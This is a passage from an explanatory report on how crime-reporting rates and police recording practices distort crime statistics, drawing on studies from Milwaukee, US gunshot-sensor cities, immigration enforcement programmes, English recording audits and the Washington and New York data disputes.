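The number of reports is the reporting rate r times the number of crimes N, so the total alone cannot show which of them changed after an event that might affect people's willingness to call the police. A 20% fall in reports could come from a 20% fall in the reporting rate alone, a 20% fall in crime alone, or a 10% rise in crime combined with a fall of about 27% in the reporting rate. Reports can also stay flat while both change, since a 25% rise in crime and a 20% fall in the reporting rate cancel out exactly.

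The number of crimes the police recorded is a poor stand-in for N because most of those records began with a call. Researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on callers, a comparison group that faces the same crime but has no new reason to keep quiet, or a survey that asks victims directly. The studies below differ mainly in which of these they use.

### Milwaukee after the beating of Frank Jude

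In October 2004 a group of white off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, leaving him with a concussion and a broken nose. The public learned of it on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* put the story and a photograph of his face on its front page.

Desmond and colleagues used an interrupted time series. They counted weekly 911 calls about crime and disorder from March 2004 to December 2005 in each of the city's 596 block groups, which are census areas of about 1,000 people. They fitted a trend to the weeks before the story and extended it past February 2005 to estimate how many calls residents would otherwise have made. They then fitted a curve to the later weeks and took the gap between the two lines as the story's effect. The model adjusted for neighbourhood, calendar month and the number of crimes the police recorded each week.

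Calls fell gradually below the expected level over the following months. Over a year, residents made about 110,000 calls, about 22,200 (roughly 17%) fewer than expected. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the shortfall, and calls there were still below the expected level more than a year later, while calls in white neighbourhoods recovered within the year.

Calls about violence fell temporarily in white neighbourhoods but not in Black ones. The calls missing from Black neighbourhoods must therefore have been mostly about other things, such as thefts and disturbances, so a dataset of violent crime would have lost less than the headline figure suggests.

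Calls about car accidents rose after the story, so a 911 failure does not explain the drop in crime calls. Milwaukee had 87 homicides from March to August 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. Homicide counts depend little on people's willingness to call the police, so a general fall in crime looks unlikely. A single six-month rise can't show that the drop in calls led to more killings.

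The adjustment for recorded crime is weaker. If residents stop calling, recorded crime falls too, so the model attributes part of the drop in calls to a drop in crime, and the estimated effect is too small. But the adjustment covers only the crimes that police count for the FBI, while the calls include noise and nuisance complaints, so a real fall in nuisances would look like a loss of trust.

The same design gave mixed results for three other cases. Calls in Milwaukee fell after New York police shot Sean Bell in 2006, and again after the local press reported in 2007 that an officer had broken a young Black man's eye socket with a flashlight. They rose after a transit officer in Oakland killed Oscar Grant in 2009. Desmond and colleagues suggest that the recession may explain the rise. If so, events unrelated to policing can change call volumes enough to hide or mimic the effect of such an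 incident.

### The dispute over the final week

The Milwaukee model fits a quadratic curve, whose shape is most sensitive to the points at the ends of the series. *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (Zoorob 2020) found that the result depended on an outlier in the last week of data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same model showed no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violence. Zoorob also used methods that rely on the weeks close to the story, which a distant outlier cannot distort, and again found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole. A plain graph of the weekly calls was flat around February 2005.

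Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, accepted that the week was a potential outlier and dropped it. They argued that the graph of calls should have risen instead of staying flat, because crime is lowest in midwinter and rises as the weather warms. Recorded crime in Milwaukee did rise from January to March 2005, while calls stayed level. When they added average weekly temperature to the model, they again found a decline. In the new estimates, calls returned to the expected level within a few months, compared with more than a year in the 2016 paper.

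The reply still finds an effect, but it is much shorter and depends on adjusting correctly for the season. That is hard to do because the data run from March 2004 to December 2005 and include only one February, nearly all of it after the story. With no earlier February for comparison, the model relies mostly on the temperature adjustment to account for the season in the weeks when the news was fresh. The 22,200 figure comes from the original model and should not be quoted without the correction.

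Zoorob's preprint *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020) analysed 25 well-publicised cases of police brutality in 22 US cities and found little evidence that 911 calls fell afterwards. Calls about assault, burglary, theft and gunshots held steady, even though surveys and news reports suggested that the events had damaged trust in the police. Zoorob concluded that people keep calling the police when they have no alternative. This fits the NCVS, in which Black victims report violence at least as often as white victims.

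A steady number of calls is evidence of a steady reporting rate only if crime was also steady. If violence rose after some of these events, the same number of calls would mean that people were less likely to report each crime.

### Counting calls against gunshots

A better test needs a count of crime that doesn't depend on people calling the police, and some cities have one for gunfire. Networks of microphones on buildings detect gunshots and locate them from differences in when the sound reaches each microphone. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024) divided the number of 911 calls to the police by the number of detected shots in 13 US cities, before and after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Their data for the year contain 12.1 million calls and 55,523 shots, all from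 neighbourhoods with microphones.

The ratio fell by more than half from the 73 days before the murder to the 73 days after it. Adjusting for the pandemic, the season and existing trends left the result much the same. The fall was similar in size in mostly white, mostly Black and mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods.

However, detected shots more than doubled, while calls fell by nearly 25%. The doubling of gunfire would have halved the ratio even if calls had not changed. Most calls in the numerator are about things other than gunfire, and there is no reason to expect burglaries or noisy parties to double because shootings did. A City Journal critique of an early draft objected to matching total calls with gunshots and argued that the study may have detected a decline in policing instead of a decline in trust. If officers patrol less, gunfire may spread, which would lower the ratio even if residents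 kept calling as before.

Ang and colleagues anticipated much of this and repeated the calculation with other numerators and denominators. These are the falls implied by their estimates:

| Calls counted | Measure of crime | Fall in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All calls to police | Detected gunshots | 63% |
| All except those likely to come from officers | Detected gunshots | 57% |
| All calls to police | People killed or injured by guns | 75% |
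| All calls to police | Gunshots plus automatic alarms | 31% |
| Calls about shots fired | Detected gunshots | 22% |

The last row comes closest to a reporting rate because it compares calls about gunfire with detected gunfire, but it is not a true rate. The average was about one call per detected shot, but several neighbours may phone about one shot and nobody about the next, and the sensors sometimes mistake fireworks for gunfire. Calls about shots fired also rose for four weeks after the murder before they dropped. The data better support a fall of about a fifth in the reporting of gunfire than a fall of a half in the reporting of crime.

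Response times changed little in the three cities where the researchers could observe them, which is some evidence against a collapse in policing. They concede that less active policing may have contributed to the gunfire itself.

The same study also uses National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) data on 8,287 incidents from 2020. The share that victims left unreported mainly because they expected the police to be indifferent, ineffective or hostile averaged 12.8% for the year and was 1.6 percentage points higher after May than before. The share unreported because the matter was private or minor hardly changed. This supports distrust as the motive, although the standard error is half the size of the 1.6-point estimate.

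The survey also suggests a much smaller effect than the ratio does. If victims nationwide had halved their reporting, say from 35% to 17.5%, the unreported share would have risen by 17.5 points. The survey covers the whole country, while the sensors cover selected, mostly poorer neighbourhoods, so both results could be right for their own populations, but only the survey measures r directly.

Less famous cases seem to have smaller effects. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) compared the blocks around police shootings in Minneapolis with nearby blocks, and estimated crime and reporting separately. According to Ang and colleagues' summary, detected gunfire rose by 3 to 6% after such a killing but calls about gunfire did not change, so calls per shot fell by about 3 to 6%. Mikdash and Zaiour found no sign that police had reduced their activity on those blocks. People on the comparison blocks may also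 have heard about the shooting, which would make the estimated effect smaller than the true one.

### Immigration enforcement: warnings and measurements

Victims who fear that they or a relative will be deported have a reason not to report a crime that has little to do with how officers behave. US police chiefs have made this argument for years. William Bratton, then head of the Los Angeles police, wrote in 2009 that immigrants in the city were "afraid to have any contact with the police". In a 2012 survey, 44% of Latinos said they would be less likely to report a crime because officers might ask about someone's immigration status. Neither Bratton's opinion nor people's predictions of their own behaviour measure how many reports were lost.

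The federal Secure Communities programme, launched in 2008, sent fingerprints taken at local jails to the Department of Homeland Security, which could ask the jail to hold the person for deportation. Technical limits meant that counties joined at different times, in an order unrelated to their crime rates. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) compares counties that had joined with counties that had not yet joined, using NCVS interviews, which give both N and r.

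Under Secure Communities, the share of crimes against Hispanic victims that were reported to the police fell by 9 percentage points from a base of 33%, while the share of Hispanic people who suffered a crime in a given month rose from 0.9% to about 1.05%, an increase of 16%. Neither figure changed for non-Hispanic people overall. The two changes offset each other, so the number of crimes against Hispanic people that reached the police stayed the same. Earlier researchers who had only police data found that the programme made no difference to crime, because the FBI's figures count only reported crimes and could not show the increase.

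Multiplying the two estimates gives a fall of about 15% in reported crime, but the direct estimate shows no fall, so the size of each effect is less certain than its direction. Frightened people may also avoid a federal interviewer, although the findings held up in checks for people who dropped out of the survey or changed how they described their ethnicity.

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that the fall in reporting caused the rise in crime, because offenders learned that Hispanic victims were less likely to call the police. Victimisation rose most where reporting fell most. Hispanic people also made up a smaller share of arrests in 75 cities, which counts against the theory that immigrants who had lost work turned to crime. A 10% fall in reporting was associated with about 5% more crime in the 2024 estimate and 7.9% more in the May 2026 version. If this link exists, r and N are not independent,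 and an analyst who corrects for lower reporting but assumes that crime stayed the same will underestimate the change in crime.

None of these estimates covers the rise in enforcement in 2025 and 2026. Even the newest version concerns Secure Communities, which worked mainly through local jails. A campaign that relies more on arrests in homes, streets or workplaces might deter more victims, or different ones, from calling the police, but we can't tell from the 9-point figure.

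### When reporting becomes safer

In July 2015, the Priority Enforcement Program replaced Secure Communities, creating the reverse experiment. Immigration officers began to concentrate on people convicted of serious crimes, so victims and witnesses with no criminal record had less to fear from contact with the police. *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting* (Jácome, 2022) studies Dallas, where police incident reports include the complainant's ethnicity.

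She compared the number of incidents reported by Hispanic residents with the number reported by white and Black residents of the same census tract, before and after the change. In the notation used here, with H for Hispanic and O for other residents, and Δ ln for the change in a logarithm (roughly a percentage change), the design estimates

Δ ln r_H + Δ ln N_H − Δ ln N_O

on the assumption that the other residents' reporting rate stayed the same. Local changes in crime that affect both groups equally cancel out. If crime against Hispanic people fell relative to crime against their neighbours, perhaps because offenders now expected them to call, the estimate understates the rise in reporting.

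Hispanic residents' reports of violent and property crime rose by about 4% relative to their neighbours' reports. The average tract had 15 such reports a quarter, so the rise was about 0.6 reports per tract per quarter, or about 1,200 across the city in the programme's six quarters. The increase came from crimes with a financial motive, where a victim might get something back. Reports of murder did not change, as expected for a crime that rarely goes unnoticed. Reports of non-criminal incidents, such as car accidents and animal bites, rose by 8%.

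A wave of crime by Hispanic offenders against Hispanic victims would produce the same pattern. Jácome checked the suspects named by white and Black complainants, whose willingness to call should not have changed, and found that the Hispanic share of those suspects stayed about the same. She also used surnames to make sure that officers had not started writing "Hispanic" more often.

Her data cannot separate reporting from recording. The Dallas files contain the reports officers wrote, not every complaint residents made. If officers became more willing to write up Hispanic residents' complaints after 2015, the result would look the same.

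Fear of deportation also does not easily explain why tracts with few non-citizens had much the same increase as tracts with many. Jácome notes that residents of tracts with many non-citizens may prefer to keep the police away. Dallas residents also had a particular reason to notice the new rules, because the county sheriff announced a similar local policy that August, the governor of Texas attacked it, and newspapers covered the dispute for months.

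The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986, which gave legal status to millions of unauthorised immigrants, seems to have had a much larger effect than the 2015 programme. Jácome reports that Comino, Mastrobuoni and Nicolò estimated that it raised these immigrants' reporting rate by about 20 percentage points. Her own 4% would amount to about 16% among unauthorised residents, who make up roughly a quarter of the city's Hispanic population, if they alone had responded. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the first is a change in percentage points and the second is a relative change. A larger effect from the amnesty would still be plausible, because an amnesty removes the risk of deportation for those who receive it, while the 2015 programme only lowered that risk and lasted 18 months.

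Both policies made reporting less dangerous but no more convenient. There is less evidence on other ways of encouraging victims to report, and Jácome wrote in 2022 that little was known about which policies work. A policy that does work will raise recorded crime, which makes the police force look worse.

### Carrying an estimate to another place or year

After George Floyd's murder, calls to the police fell in Los Angeles and rose in New York, according to a study by Brantingham and others that Ang and colleagues cite. Because cities can respond to the same event in opposite directions, an average over 13 cities is a poor guide to the response in another city. The sensor results also stop at the end of 2020, when the pandemic had already changed where people spent their time and who was around to see a crime.

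Most of these designs estimate the relative change in reporting but not its level. If residents of a neighbourhood make 17% fewer reports for the same amount of crime, their reporting rate may have fallen from 0.60 to 0.50 or from 0.30 to 0.25. For every 1,000 crimes, the number that never reach the police would rise from 400 to 500 in the first case and from 700 to 750 in the second. The relative change is enough to adjust a neighbourhood's records for comparison between years, but comparing two neighbourhoods requires the reporting rate in each.

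## Audits and observation: how police decide what to record

Victim surveys and natural experiments mostly concern the reporting rate. Researchers have measured the second loss, which happens when officers decide what to write down, in two ways. Observers have ridden in patrol cars and watched officers decide, and auditors have reviewed recorded phone calls, worked out what the police should have entered and checked whether they did.

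### The decisions behind a record

An officer first decides whether a crime took place. In England and Wales, officers must record a crime once they think it more likely than not that one happened. If a driver reports a broken car window, a vandal or a stone from a passing lorry may have broken it, and the officer has to decide which is more likely without having seen it happen.

The officer then chooses an offence. A man who says that someone shoved him and grabbed at his bag could be recorded as the victim of an attempted robbery, an attempted theft or an assault. The officer may also have to decide how many crimes to record. If a woman's former partner has followed her, sent her threats and smashed her windscreen, that could be one crime or three. Since May 2023 the English rules have called for one, normally the stalking. A supervisor can later change the offence or cancel the record.

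These choices distort a dataset in different ways. A crime that officers never enter is missing from every count. A downgraded crime is missing from the published figures if police publish only the serious categories. When officers merge several crimes into one, they hide that someone was a victim more than once. Police can cancel a crime weeks after first entering it, so two analysts who download the same month's burglaries at different times may get different numbers.

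### Watching officers decide

In the summer of 1966, observers rode with patrol officers in Boston, Chicago and Washington, D.C., and noted what happened when people complained of a crime. Black (1972), in *Production of Crime Rates*, first published in 1970, analysed the encounters in which the suspect had already gone, so officers had little to go on except the complainant's word. Officers wrote an official report in 72% of the felony cases and 53% of the misdemeanours, leaving the rest out of the official records.

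The seriousness of the crime was one of several influences on whether officers recorded it. Officers tended to do what the complainant wanted, so someone who asked for a report was much more likely to get one than someone who preferred to settle the matter informally. They recorded crimes by strangers more often than crimes by friends, neighbours or relatives. They were most likely to record a complaint from someone deferential, less likely if the person was civil, and least likely if the person was hostile.

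Black found no evidence that officers discriminated by race, but more crimes may still have gone unrecorded in Black neighbourhoods. Officers who apply the same habits everywhere will write fewer reports in a district where residents have had bad experiences with the police and show them less deference.

In the victim survey, victims often treat an assault by someone they know as a private matter and don't call the police. The officers in 1966 were also less inclined to record these assaults when victims did call. Suppose victims report 50% of assaults by strangers and 40% of those by acquaintances, and officers record 80% of the reports about strangers and 50% of those about acquaintances. Police data would then include 40% of assaults by strangers and 20% of those by acquaintances. An analyst who corrected only for reporting would still undercount violence between acquaintances relative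 to violence between strangers.

Officers may record more crimes when an observer is in the car, in which case the study underestimated how many went unrecorded. The study is also sixty years old. An officer in 1966 who wrote nothing down left little trace of the encounter, but call centres now log each call, so auditors can start from the log.

### How a recording audit works

The most thorough audits come from England and Wales, where a government inspectorate has tested all 43 police forces repeatedly since 2014. The inspectorate, then called Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), now also covers fire services and is called HMICFRS. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* (2025) describes the method. Each force hands over its records of crime-related incidents for the previous three months, along with all its domestic abuse incidents. The inspectors draw a random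 sample, listen to the phone calls, read any forms officers filled in and decide which crimes the rules required the force to record. They then check whether those crimes are in the force's database.

The share they find is the recording rate, q. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*, part of a 2024 review of the police figures, the inspectors do this separately for violence, sexual offences and everything else, and weight the results. In the notation used here,

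q = w_V × q_V + w_S × q_S + w_O × q_O

where each w is a group's share of reported crime. The weights matter because the inspectors deliberately examine more sexual offences than a simple random sample would contain, and without weights the national rate would lean towards them.

Between 2021 and 2025 the inspectors reviewed 19,414 records, or about 450 per force. At a recording rate of 92%, a simple random sample of 450 records has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the regulator's listed margins for individual forces are mostly between 1.5 and 2.8 points. The audits can therefore distinguish forces that record crime well from those that record it badly, but they are not precise enough to rank the forces in between.

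This kind of audit can only check incidents that were logged. If a victim stops an officer in the street and the officer talks her out of making a complaint, auditors have no call to listen to, but Black's observers would have seen the conversation.

### What the inspectors found

These are the estimated percentages of reported crimes that police in England and Wales recorded:

| Inspections | All crime | Violence | Sexual offences |
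|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| 2016–20 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 93.6 |
| 2021–22 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 96.2 |
| 2023–25 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 95.9 |

HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014) estimated from a sample of 6,880 reported crimes that police nationally failed to record more than 800,000 crimes reported to them each year. When officers did make a record, they classified it correctly in 96% of cases, so police in England failed to record crimes far more often than they recorded the wrong offence.

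The inspectors attributed the missing crimes mainly to causes other than dishonesty. According to a summary on the blog of Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, poor supervision accounted for almost a quarter of the missing crimes, ignorance of the rules for 21%, and police or victims losing interest for more than a quarter. In 7% of the failures, officers had not believed the victim, most often in cases of sexual offences, robbery and burglary.

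Police recording improved quickly once it was audited, which makes recorded crime harder to compare over time. If the public had reported the same number of crimes in 2014 and in 2021–22, better recording alone would have raised recorded violence by about 35%, sexual offences by 30% and all crime by 15%. The regulator agrees that better recording contributed to the rise in recorded crime between 2015 and 2020. Anyone who fitted a model to those years without the audit results would mistake better recording for a large rise in violence in England.

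The last row of the table is not quite comparable with the others. Before May 2023, a force that heard about stalking and an assault by the same person had to record both, and now it has to record only one. The change made violence recording look better under the inspectors' usual calculation, although they think forces also improved.

Individual forces recorded between 86.4% and 98.1% of reported crime in the 2021–25 audits, and the ranking of some forces changed. Sussex recorded 94.6% in 2016 and 85.6% in the 2021–22 programme, while neighbouring Kent's rate rose from 83.6% to 96.7% between two rounds of inspections. If reported crime had stayed the same in both counties, Kent's recorded crime would have risen by 28% relative to Sussex's.

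Police forces differ even more in how quickly they record crimes than in how completely they record them. On average, forces recorded 78.1% of crimes within 24 hours, but one recorded only 2.6% in that time and took over a week to record most of its crimes. A model updated daily with that force's data would be missing most crimes from the past week.

The inspectors also found 379 crime records, 2.3% of the 16,257 in their sample, that forces should not have created, such as duplicates and records of accidental damage. Police recorded 5.31 million crimes in the year to March 2025. Removing 2.3% leaves 5.19 million genuine records. If these are 94.8% of the crimes that should have been recorded, police should have recorded about 5.47 million, so about 285,000 were missing. The total was only 3% too low because the surplus records made up for some of the missing ones. This makes the national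 count more accurate, but both kinds of error still affect a model trained on individual records.

The Office for Statistics Regulation removed the police figures' accreditation as National Statistics in 2014. Its 2024 review, *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, expressed more confidence in the data but did not restore the accreditation. The regulator wants the Home Office, which collects the figures, to learn how forces check their own data and how their seven different IT systems affect it. The Home Office's checks cannot tell whether an officer recorded the right crime, so nobody outside a force knows how well it records crime between inspections, which happen every three to five years. According to the Office for National Statistics' *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), statisticians were still working through the resulting action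 plan in July 2026.

### Crimes filed as something else

The headline rates probably overstate how much reported crime police record, because inspectors take their main sample from incidents where they expect to find a crime. Inspectors also checked a separate set of incidents that forces had closed as "antisocial behaviour personal", meaning nuisance aimed at a particular person or group. Forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in these files, and half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment. HMIC warned in 2014 that crimes hidden among antisocial behaviour incidents could bring the true number of reported crimes left unrecorded above 800,000.

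Officers have trouble with harassment, stalking and controlling behaviour because each incident can look trivial by itself. The inspectors examined 513 reports that involved one of these offences and no other crime. Forces recorded 74% correctly, recorded 5% as harassment when they were stalking, and recorded nothing for 21%. These offences made up 37.9% of all unrecorded violence, and minor assaults made up more than half.

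Most of the violence that police in England fail to record therefore falls into the less serious legal categories, and a dataset of serious woundings should include nearly all of those reported to them. But legal category is a poor guide to danger in these cases. In one of the inspectors' examples, a woman told the police that her partner controlled what she did, had hurt her before and was getting worse, and the force recorded no crime.

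### Cancelled and unconfirmed rapes

Police in England used to call it "no-criming" when they cancelled a crime record after deciding that no crime took place. Some cancellations are right, for example when a man reports his car stolen and then learns that the council towed it. In 2014, HMIC reviewed 3,246 cancellations and judged 664 of them, about a fifth, to be wrong. The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law, reports that 200 of the 1,077 rape cancellations were wrong, and that the share was more than two-fifths in the worst forces. In 22% of the rape cancellations, the inspectors found no evidence that anyone had told the victim.

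Police cancelled 7.3% of recorded rapes, compared with 3.1% of recorded crimes overall. The higher rate does not prove that officers were too sceptical, because only a review of the files can show which cancellations were wrong. If about a fifth were wrong, as the review suggests, wrongful cancellation removed about 1.4% of recorded rapes. Failure to record reports reduced the figures much more, since forces had not recorded 37 of the 316 reported rapes that the inspectors examined, or 11.7%.

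In 2015 the Home Office created a category called N100, which forces use instead of a crime record for reports of rape that the victim has not confirmed, that credible evidence contradicts, or that belong to another police area. The category made the crime figures more precise, but it also gave officers another way to record a rape without counting it as a crime. Of 1,892 rapes in the 2021–25 audits, forces recorded 1,760 (93.0%) correctly. They recorded 64 of the others as N100s and 26 as a different crime, and did not record the remaining 42. In one case paramedics told the police that a patient had said she was raped. The force logged an N100 because she would not speak to officers, although under the rules a professional's report is enough for a crime record.

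Forces also made mistakes in the other direction, using N100 in only 69.4% of the cases that called for it and recording some unconfirmed reports as rapes. Anyone who compares rape figures across forces should add the N100s to the recorded crimes and see whether the ranking changes.

The best US evidence on unfounding comes from Eckhouse (2020), who linked managing police officers by statistics to more rapes marked as unfounded and more arrests for minor offences. If the link is causal, the practice lowers the count of a crime that victims report and raises the count of crimes that police discover.

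### Why targets invite downgrading

Suppose a police commander's officers learn of 200 robberies in a quarter and record 180 of them, and her chief wants recorded robbery down by 5%, or nine records. At the same recording rate, she could achieve this by preventing ten robberies, which takes patrols, time and some luck, or by having nine reports rewritten as thefts. Rewriting reports takes less effort and works even in a quarter when robbery is rising. In borderline cases, a supervisor can lower the count without writing anything false by always choosing the lesser of two defensible offences.

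New York's police built this kind of pressure into their management in the early 1990s with Compstat, a system of regular meetings where commanders answer for the crime figures in their precincts. Washington adopted parts of it from 2002. Mother Jones' *Just Like in "The Wire," Real FBI Crime Stats Are "Juked"* (2012) reports that John Eterno, a criminologist and retired New York police captain, lectured FBI agents on commanders who manipulated their figures, drawing on a survey of 400 retired commanders. Eterno, Verma and Silverman anonymously surveyed 1,770 retired New York officers, including some who had left before Compstat, for *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (2016). They concluded that misuse of the system and pressure from managers were key reasons officers manipulated crime reports.

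Retired officers can speak freely, but those with a grudge may be more likely to answer a survey, and their memories cannot establish how many reports were altered. The New York police department commissioned a review after whistleblowers came forward. David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, who completed it in 2013, concluded that misclassified reports could have an appreciable effect on some of the city's crime rates and recommended stronger internal checks.

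HMIC also looked for manipulation of crime records in England in 2014 but found less evidence of it. Many officers alleged in an online survey that colleagues manipulated records, but none produced firm evidence. Several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. The inspectors blamed most of the unrecorded crime on weak supervision and ignorance of the rules. Incentives could still play a part, because commanders have less reason to correct mistakes that make their force look good, such as failing to record minor assaults.

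The usual remedy is to separate the staff who record crimes from those judged on the figures. One English force told the regulator that it keeps a "sterile corridor" between its recording and performance teams.

### Washington, D.C.

In August 2025, President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington and put the city's police under federal control, while the city's figures showed crime falling. A national dispute developed over whether officers had downgraded crimes to produce that fall.

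The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee interviewed the commanders of all seven patrol districts and a suspended former commander. In December, it accused the police chief of pressing commanders to lower the published figures by any means (*Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report*, 2025). According to the committee, the chief berated commanders who reported rising crime, moved or demoted some of them, and pushed for wider use of intermediate offences. Using these offences can lower the published figures because Crime Cards, which the public sees, covers only nine categories, and an assault that officers file outside those categories does not appear there. The chief had announced her resignation a few days before the accusation.

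Five days later the committee's Democratic staff published a rebuttal, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks on the Metropolitan Police Department*, arguing that the evidence showed crime had fallen significantly since 2023. The US Attorney's Office for the District had also investigated and drafted a memorandum. The mayor then asked the city's inspector general to investigate the allegations.

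Both parties could be partly right. Suppose that robberies known to the police fell from 1,000 to 800, and that the share recorded as robberies fell from 90% to 85% as officers downgraded more of them. Recorded robberies would fall from 900 to 680, or 24%, although robberies known to the police fell by only 20%. The testimony of eight commanders is serious evidence of pressure, but it doesn't establish the later recording rate. The committee said it still wanted documents to establish how, and how far, officers had suppressed reports of serious crime.

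The D.C. Office of the Inspector General did not supply the number either, because its inspectors examined the department's controls and did not test whether past figures were accurate. They chose this scope to avoid duplicating the other investigations. Their findings, published in July 2026, describe how recording could go wrong and who would have noticed.

Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit outside the patrol chain of command read incident reports, checked that the offence matched the narrative and sent back those that did not. Its coordinator made the final decision when officers and supervisors disagreed about an offence. The department disbanded the unit when it changed its records system and never replaced the unit, although the written rules still assigned it duties. District supervisors then took over the reviews, but they worked for commanders who were judged on the crime figures.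 In thirty interviews and a series of ride-alongs, inspectors heard of supervisors who had influenced classifications to match a desired crime trend, and of staff who had no safe way to complain about it.

The inspectors sampled 107 reports that supervisors had rejected, all begun between 2021 and 2025. In 66 of them, or 62%, the narrative was blank or inadequate or other required information was missing, and the software had let the officer submit the report anyway. In 13 cases the supervisor had sent the report back without saying why. Because the sample contains only rejected reports, the 62% is not an error rate for the department's reports in general. The sample also leaves out faults in the reports supervisors approved, which are the ones that affect the crime figures.

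The missing unit also cannot explain a sudden fall in crime. The department had no independent review from 2013 onwards, and a weakness that lasts twelve years lowers the recording rate in all of those years. It would distort the trend after 2023 only if someone had started using it more. The records system logs who edits each report, so an investigator could count, for each year, the approved reports that were later changed to a lesser offence and see whether the number jumped. No unit was routinely reviewing those logs when the inspectors visited.

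The department accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations. It has set up an office to audit reports and planned to have it fully working by the start of 2027. But it declined to compare 911 calls with the resulting reports because it expects the call-takers' categories to change, and the inspectors asked it to reconsider. Such changes mean that a mismatch isn't always an error, but the department could still make the comparison by listening to the calls, as the English inspectors do, instead of relying on the call-taker's category. An audit that starts from finished reports can find downgraded crimes, but not crimes for which nobody wrote a report.

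### New York and Dallas

New York's crime figures change after publication mostly because police reclassify offences, although the changes can look like manipulation. Hall (2026), in *Reality Check*, compared the police department's first count of major crimes for February 2025 with the updated count for that month a year later. The total had grown from 7,821 to 8,250, subway crimes from 135 to 162 and murders from 19 to 24. Late reports don't explain the increase, because the department dates each crime by the day someone reported it. Police may instead upgrade an offence, for example from misdemeanour to felony assault when a hospital scan shows a broken jaw.

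Over eight years, revisions consistently raised the department's crime counts, but the department compares this year's first count with last year's revised one. In March 2026 it announced that major crime had fallen by about 8% in February. If the new count grows by 5.5%, as the previous February's did, the fall will shrink to about 3%. Hall considers this neither error nor fraud, but the method makes the change in crime look better than it is every month, and a department with no incentive to look good might have changed it.

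The New York City Council's public safety committee called a hearing for 16 September 2026 on how the NYPD collects and audits its data. The police told ABC7 New York that they had several layers of internal auditing, with teams that only check classifications (*NYC Council to question NYPD on how crime data is collected*, 2026). If those teams publish an error rate and the direction of the errors, outsiders will be able to judge how well the auditing works.

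Auditors tested finished records for the City of Dallas' *Audit of Dallas Police Department's Efforts to Protect Victims of Domestic Violence* (2025), which covers June 2021 to June 2023. They checked 60 of the 21,830 assaults that police had filed as unrelated to domestic violence and found that all 60 were filed correctly. They also read four of ten domestic cases filed as disorderly conduct and found that none of the four should have been filed as a more serious offence.

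A sample of 60 with no errors could still leave many misfiled cases undetected. If officers had misfiled 5% of the assaults, auditors would still draw 60 correct ones about once in 22 attempts, so the result is just compatible with roughly 1,000 misfiled cases. It does rule out large-scale downgrading within that category. Because the auditors started from assault records, they could not detect calls about violence at home that ended without any record.

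### Misreporting in both directions

*Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) questions the usual assumption that police who misreport crime report too little. It uses a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of people who each choose their best action given what the others do. In the model, an offender decides whether to commit a crime, and an enforcer, such as a police force, decides how hard to work and what to report, knowing that others will judge it by the report.

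The enforcer in the model reports too little crime or too much, depending on the conditions. The same conditions can also have more than one stable outcome, so two cities with similar crime and rules could settle into different reporting habits. Making the figures harder to manipulate can increase misreporting. One plausible reason is that people trust the figures more when they are hard to fake, which makes a false figure more persuasive and gives the enforcer more reason to produce one.

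Gibilisco and Horz also show that a policy's measured effect on reported crime will be larger or smaller than its effect on true crime. In the robbery example for Washington, a researcher who credited the fall to a new patrol scheme would overstate the scheme's effect by about a fifth. If the scheme had also made officers more careful with their paperwork, the researcher would understate the effect.

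The model is theoretical and does not estimate how often either case occurs. Over-recording, the less familiar case, has occurred in England. Because the inspectorate, HMICFRS, grades forces on the crimes they fail to record, some have taken an approach described to the regulator as "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". The inspectors found up to 5% surplus crimes in some forces, often those trying hardest to improve. Police under pressure to pass an audit will probably err in the opposite direction from those under pressure to hit a crime target, so an analyst who corrects for under-recording everywhere will make the figures from forces under audit pressure less accurate.

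### Whose reports go missing

The evidence is weakest on whether officers discard more reports from some people or places than from others, which analysts need to know to compare neighbourhoods.

In the English audits, recording rates differed modestly by type of victim. Forces recorded 89.9% of crimes in domestic abuse incidents and 89.5% of those in a smaller sample involving vulnerable adults and children, compared with roughly 94% of all crimes over the same years. Domestic abuse incidents accounted for 22.8% of crimes, so forces must have recorded about 95% of other crimes. A district with twice the usual share of domestic abuse would then have an overall recording rate only about one percentage point lower. At today's English rates, differences in the mix of crime between districts therefore distort crime maps only slightly. They distorted them more in 2014, when forces recorded two-thirds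 of violence and four-fifths of all crime.

Bias against particular people or places, beyond what the mix of offences explains, is much harder to measure. An audit that samples 450 records per force has, on average, only four or five per neighbourhood in a force with a hundred neighbourhoods. Forces nearly always enter the victim's race in a crime record, but a report that officers dropped has no crime record, so an auditor would have to learn the caller's race some other way. Forces rarely enter disability or sexual orientation, even for the crimes they do record.

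In Black's observations from 1966, complainants' class and manners affected police decisions, but their race did not. In the Kensington study, one of a few scattered cases, police tended to reject the complaints of white working-class residents. Officers in both took some complainants more seriously than others, but neither study provides a rate that could be applied to an American city today.

Many cities could already make a first estimate of the recording rate from their 911 logs and incident databases. An analyst could calculate the share of burglary calls in each district that led to a burglary report. This share would understate the recording rate nearly everywhere, because some callers are mistaken and several may phone about the same break-in. But if it were 70% in one district and 45% in another, auditors could start by listening to calls from the second.

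## Independent counts: where and when police records mislead

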